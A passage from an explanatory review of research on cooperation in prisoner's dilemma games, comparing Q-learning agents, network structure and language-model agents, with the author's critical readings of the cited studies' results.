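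new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (payoff + γ × highest value in the next situation)

The learning rate α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future payoffs count.

Suppose α is 0.1, γ is 0.9 and both actions have a value of 2. Cooperating has a payoff of 0.45 and leads to a situation worth 3, while defecting has a payoff of 0.55 and leads to a situation worth 2. The value of cooperating rises to 2.115 if the agent cooperates, but the value of defecting rises only to 2.035 if it defects. So a Q-learner can come to prefer the action with the lower immediate payoff, something the reinforcement rule doesn't allow.

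A Q-learner also has no fixed standard of satisfaction. Adding an amount k to every payoff eventually adds k/(1 − γ) to every value, so the ranking of the two actions stays the same. But the same change can alter how many reinforcement agents cooperate.

### How two learners arrive at Pavlov

Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that two Q-learners can move from constant defection to Pavlov. Their table has four rows, one for each combination of the last two actions, and both agents use the same table. Pavlov can last only if random actions are rare and

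γ > (T − R)/(R − P)

The numerator is what an agent gains by defecting once against a cooperator. The denominator is what it loses in the next round, when both defect before returning to cooperation. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the right side equals 1, so no discount factor is high enough. The same payoffs put Pavlov on the borderline in the evolutionary models. With Szilagyi's payoffs (T = 1.5, R = 1, P = −0.5 and S = −1), γ only needs to exceed 1/3.

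The agents also need suitable starting values. With Szilagyi's payoffs, γ = 0.6 and no random actions, two agents who begin by defecting in every situation go through three phases:

1. **Constant defection.** Both receive −0.5 every round, so the value of defecting after mutual defection sinks towards −0.5/(1 − 0.6) = −1.25. If the starting value of cooperating in this situation is higher than −1.25, cooperation eventually becomes the better option.
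2. **Alternation.** The agents now cooperate after mutual defection but still defect after mutual cooperation. The value of defecting after mutual cooperation moves towards 0.156. If the starting value of cooperating there is higher, the agents stop defecting.
3. **Pavlov.** They cooperate in every round, and the value of doing so approaches 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5.

The starting value of cooperating must also be below 0.156 after mutual defection and below 2.5 after mutual cooperation. Within these limits, high starting values work rather like an aspiration level, because the agents give up defection when it brings less than they expected from cooperation.

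The agents still learn to cooperate with high probability when they rarely act at random and have a low learning rate. In simulations with different payoffs, cooperation disappeared when ε reached 0.2. Bertrand and colleagues also trained a neural network in place of the table, and it learned the Pavlov strategy after about 6,000 updates.

The proof depends on the shared table, which makes both agents change their preferences together. Neither ever has to cooperate alone with a defector, the situation that trapped Pavlovian agents who took turns. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, report that two independent learners with separate tables also sustain cooperation through Pavlov (win-stay, lose-shift) if they learn slowly and give enough weight to the future.

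### Most cooperation with three neighbours

In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026) varied the number of neighbours from 1 to 12. They placed 2,500 agents on a 50 by 50 grid with joined edges, ran each simulation for two million rounds, and averaged the last 10,000 rounds over 50 runs. The learning rate was 0.1, the discount factor 0.9 and ε 0.01. The payoffs were T = 1.1, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.1, equivalent to a donation game with a benefit of 1.1 and a cost of 0.1. The benefit is 11 times the cost, so the temptation to defect is mild.

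Cooperation rose from one neighbour to three and then declined. Ku and colleagues plot the cooperation ratio without listing its values, but we can estimate it from how long agents kept to one action:

| Neighbours | Average run of cooperation | Average run of defection | Switches per round | Estimated cooperation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | very short | very long | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 8 rounds | 20 rounds | 0.089 | 0.3 |
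| 3 | 6 rounds | 15 rounds | – | 0.3 |
| 12 | 1 round | about 13 rounds | 0.14 | 0.07 |

The estimates are too rough to distinguish the effect of two neighbours from that of three. But they show that most agents defect even at the best neighbourhood size, although the dilemma is mild.

Ku and colleagues then used a scale-free network, in which most agents have few neighbours and a few hubs have very many. Cooperation was highest among agents with four neighbours, while the hubs hardly cooperated. Among imitators on such networks, hubs usually cooperate and support cooperation around them.

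These agents can't learn Pavlov, however far-sighted they are, because their table has one row for each possible number of cooperating neighbours and doesn't record the agent's own last action. Pavlov needs that information to tell mutual cooperation from having exploited a cooperator. The agents can learn to cooperate more readily when more neighbours cooperate, and on the grid they did.

### Does the size of the table explain the decline?

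Ku and colleagues explain the peak as a balance between having enough information and being able to use it. With one neighbour, agents learn to defect and keep defecting. With 12, the table has 13 rows, compared with four for three neighbours, and agents get too little practice with many rows, so their behaviour becomes nearly random.

The tests with other learning rates partly support this. A higher rate reduced cooperation in small neighbourhoods but raised it in large ones, as expected if agents with many neighbours had too little experience of each situation. However, cooperation still peaked at an intermediate neighbourhood size.

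The estimates in the table suggest the opposite. Random behaviour would give a cooperation ratio near one half, not 0.07. Agents also seldom need the rows they have practised little, so those rows have little effect on their behaviour. If each agent cooperates independently with a probability of 7%, an agent with 12 neighbours has at most three cooperating neighbours in 99% of rounds. It therefore uses about as many rows as an agent with three neighbours. Agents in the simulations also mostly had between zero and three cooperating neighbours.

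Reciprocity could also explain the decline. If neighbours cooperate in proportion to how many of their own neighbours did, cooperation is worthwhile when b/c > k. Here b/c is 11, or 9.9 after discounting the next round's benefit, so cooperation is worthwhile with up to nine neighbours. If the neighbours respond only a third as strongly, the limit falls to three. The explanation fits the finding that cooperation became negligible at every neighbourhood size when γ was 0.7 or lower, because the benefit of reciprocity always comes later.

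*Catalytic evolution of cooperation in a population with behavioural bimodality* (2024) shows that neighbours' responses strongly affect what Q-learners prefer to do. Q-learners with no tit-for-tat players among their four neighbours preferred to defect in every situation, while those with at least two such neighbours preferred to cooperate in every situation.

A direct test would change the number of neighbours while keeping the table the same size. *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes close, using Q-learners whose table doesn't include their neighbours' actions. Cooperation rose steadily as more cells of the grid were empty and agents had fewer neighbours. Cooperation can therefore decline in larger neighbourhoods without a larger table, though empty cells also cut the grid into isolated groups.

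The hubs are better evidence for Ku and colleagues' explanation. Hubs defect, even though reciprocity should make cooperation especially worthwhile for them: most of a hub's neighbours have few other neighbours, so they should respond strongly to what the hub does. But a hub with 50 neighbours has 51 rows, and having 12 cooperating neighbours is worth almost the same as having 13. Such small differences may be too hard to learn when all the other agents keep changing their behaviour.

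A simpler explanation for the rise in cooperation from one neighbour to three may be that more of the links become mutual. Each agent on the grid chooses its neighbours at random from the nearest cells, and Ku and colleagues don't say that these choices are mutual. If they aren't, the chance that a given neighbour also responds to the agent is 25% with one neighbour, 75% with three and 100% with four. However, links on the scale-free network are mutual, and cooperation there still rises from two neighbours to four. Agents with two neighbours there are often linked to defecting hubs, which may account for some of that rise.

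Changing what counts as a reward has a larger effect than any of this. In *Emergence of cooperation*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Q-learners on a 100 by 100 grid reputations that rose when they cooperated and fell when they defected. The better the reputations around an agent, the more its reward depended on its four neighbours' payoffs and the less on its own. Cooperation spread in clusters, and every agent could end up cooperating for temptations up to T = 1.42.

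This result is weak evidence about ordinary Q-learners, because the reward rule can remove the dilemma. At T = 1.42, cooperating lowers an agent's own average payoff by 0.42 and raises its neighbours' average payoff by 0.355. When the neighbours' payoffs make up more than 54% of the reward, cooperating earns a higher immediate reward than defecting.

### More defection on denser networks

Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, keep the information fixed while the number of neighbours varies. Each of their 32 agents has its own neural network and plays one random neighbour at a time, knowing only that neighbour's last action. The benefit-to-cost ratio is 5 and γ is 0.99. They ran 100,000 rounds on 100 networks of each of three types:

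| Network | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Chance of a link between two agents, from 0.1 to 1 | Complete mutual defection in most runs when the chance was above 0.2 |
| Small-world | Share of links rewired at random, with four neighbours per agent on average | More mutual defection with more rewiring |
| Scale-free | Links added with each new agent, from 1 to 4 | More mutual defection with more links |

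A linking chance of 0.2 gives each agent about six neighbours. Agents defected more in denser networks even though they received no more information, so this study also shows that cooperation can decline without a larger table.

Son and colleagues argue that an agent with many neighbours is less likely to meet the same strategy several times in a row, which has a similar effect to a lower discount factor γ. Against a partner who copies the agent's last action, steady cooperation is worthwhile only if γ is above 0.2. The argument seems incomplete, because whichever partner comes next also sees the agent's last action and can respond to it.

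The average number of neighbours stayed at four in the small-world networks, so it can't explain those results. Son and colleagues attribute them to path length, the average number of links between two agents. Mutual defection stayed below 60% when the path length was above 3.5 and could exceed 90% when it was below 3. They suggest that defection spreads faster when fewer links separate the agents. But rewiring also reduces the number of neighbours that adjacent agents share, so these runs can't show which of the two changes matters.

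In a second experiment, any agent could choose any other as its partner, and some agents also received the partner's identity. Mutual cooperation became common when agents did not receive identities, but fell below 30% when they received identities and a record of only one past action. A defector then only had to learn to exploit the one partner it had chosen, while a cooperator attracted many partners and had to learn how to treat each of them. Mutual cooperation rose above 50% again when the record covered five or ten actions.

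Being able to treat partners differently thus helps agents that already follow two-player Pavlov, but it can make cooperation harder for agents that still have to learn a strategy.

### Language models with personality types

Language models choose actions from a written description of the rules and the game so far, without updating a table as they play. In *NetworkGames*, Qiu (2025) gave 50 agents personality types from the 16 in the Myers-Briggs test. All agents used LLaMA-3.2-3B, a small model from 2024, and the payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each agent chose a separate action for each neighbour, knowing the neighbour's personality type, their past games and the share of its neighbours who had cooperated in the last round.

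Qiu's cooperation rate is the share of links on which both agents cooperate, so it is lower than the share of cooperative actions. On the regular network, for example, the average payoff implies that about 67% of actions were cooperative, although the reported rate was 48%. These are the rates over 20 rounds for three different random set-ups:

| Network | First set-up | Second set-up | Third set-up |
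|---|---|---|---|
| Regular, four neighbours each | 0.478 | 0.646 | 0.521 |
| Small-world, 10% of links rewired | 0.456 | 0.627 | 0.510 |
| Small-world, 50% of links rewired | 0.367 | 0.581 | 0.478 |
| Scale-free | 0.420 | 0.545 | 0.455 |

The regular network had the most cooperation in every set-up, but cooperation on the same network varied more between set-ups than it did between the four networks within any one set-up. With two other small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, cooperation was only about 0.01 higher on the regular network than on the more heavily rewired one, and Gemma 3 cooperated most on the scale-free network.

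In Qiu's measurements, the regular network had the most cooperation of the four networks, although it was the least tightly knit. Only 9% of the pairs of an agent's neighbours were linked to each other on the regular network, compared with 34% on the small-world network with little rewiring. This contradicts Qiu's conclusion that long-distance links let defection break into tightly knit groups of cooperators.

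The network influenced these agents only through the sentence about their neighbours' last actions. When Qiu removed that sentence, the network became a collection of separate pairs, and the cooperation rate fell to between 0.23 and 0.25 on all four networks. In separate two-player games, agents cooperated 49% of the time, so two agents choosing independently would both cooperate in 24% of rounds.

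These agents show little Pavlovian behaviour. A Pavlovian agent has to know how its last action turned out, but removing the record of past rounds from two-player games left cooperation at 49%. Personality descriptions mattered far more than this record. Agents with "feeling" types cooperated 76% of the time, and agents with "thinking" types 22%. Agents given no personality information about themselves or their partners cooperated 7% of the time.

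Qiu also changed the personalities of the five best-connected agents, or hubs, on the scale-free network. The cooperation rate was 28% when all five were ENTJ, a "thinking" type, 44% when their types were randomly assigned, and 67% when all five were ESFJ, a "feeling" type. Switching the hubs from ENTJ to ESFJ also raised cooperation from 37% to 70% in the second set-up, from 28% to 55% in the third, and from 39% to 62% in a network of 300 agents with 30 hubs.

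Part of this rise would occur even if no other agent changed its behaviour. On a network of this kind, the five best-connected of 50 agents should be involved in roughly 40% of all links, and none of those links can count as cooperative if these five defect. Qiu would need to report the cooperation rate on the remaining links to show how far the hubs influenced other agents.

### Fixed neighbours and newer models

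*Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents* (Han, Battu and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiments of Rand and colleagues with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in place of people. On a ring of eight agents with two neighbours each and b/c = 6, GPT-4 cooperated more when its partners changed than when they stayed the same, the opposite of what people had done.

GPT-3.5 alternated between higher and lower cooperation every second round, much as two Pavlovian agents do when their aspiration level is above R. The resemblance may be superficial, though, since GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time whatever the payoffs or the number of neighbours.

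In groups of 25, GPT-4 responded to both the number of neighbours and the benefit-to-cost ratio. It cooperated most when it had two neighbours and the ratio was high, and much less when the ratio was no higher than the number of neighbours. Han and colleagues nevertheless conclude that language models hardly respond to network structure, which fits their results for GPT-3.5 better than those for GPT-4. They averaged only five runs per setting.

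They also tested single agents while controlling the actions of each agent's four neighbours. Claude and GPT-4 mostly cooperated while all four neighbours cooperated and almost stopped when three defected. A Pavlovian agent would keep returning to cooperation in that position, because defecting among defectors also brings a bad payoff. The paper's discussion instead describes these runs as a drift towards random choices, so this evidence is weak.

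Cooperation was also higher with fewer neighbours in *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026). Eight agents played a donation game with b/c = 2 for 16 rounds and could add or drop links. Groups of Gemma 3 agents cooperated 19% of the time when they started on a small-world network, 47% on a scale-free one and 76% on a random one. Fardnia and colleagues credit the random network's structure, but the number of neighbours could explain the same order. In their mixed groups, agents started with an average of 6.25 neighbours on the small-world network, 3.5 on the scale-free one and 2.5 on the random one. Mistral agents always cooperated on all three networks. Instructions also mattered. Cooperation averaged 65% with neutral instructions, 89% when agents were told to maximise their own wealth and 93% when told to maximise society's.

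The largest test with newer models is by Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*. They put nine openly available models through the experiment that Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues had run with people, using the same payoffs and networks. The models cooperated at very different levels on the grid of 625 agents. Llama 4 came closest to the human average, so they used it for the remaining comparisons:

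| Condition | Llama 4 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed neighbours | 0.291 | 0.368 |
| Irregular network, fixed neighbours | 0.314 | 0.405 |
| Grid, changing neighbours | 0.238 | 0.292 |
| Irregular network, changing neighbours | 0.361 | 0.322 |

When neighbours were fixed, the shape of the network had little effect on how much Llama 4 cooperated, as with people and with Cimini and Sánchez's aspiration learners. But how much Ku and colleagues' Q-learners cooperated depended strongly on how many neighbours they had.

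Llama 4's average was similar to people's, but Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues found that it responded differently to its neighbours' actions. They had chosen it from nine models because its average was close, so the match on the grid is partly a result of that choice.

Llama 4 agents also varied far less than people in how often they cooperated. On the grid with fixed neighbours, the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates was 0.170 for people and 0.069 for Llama 4. If every agent had cooperated with probability 0.291 in each of about 50 rounds, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of 0.064.
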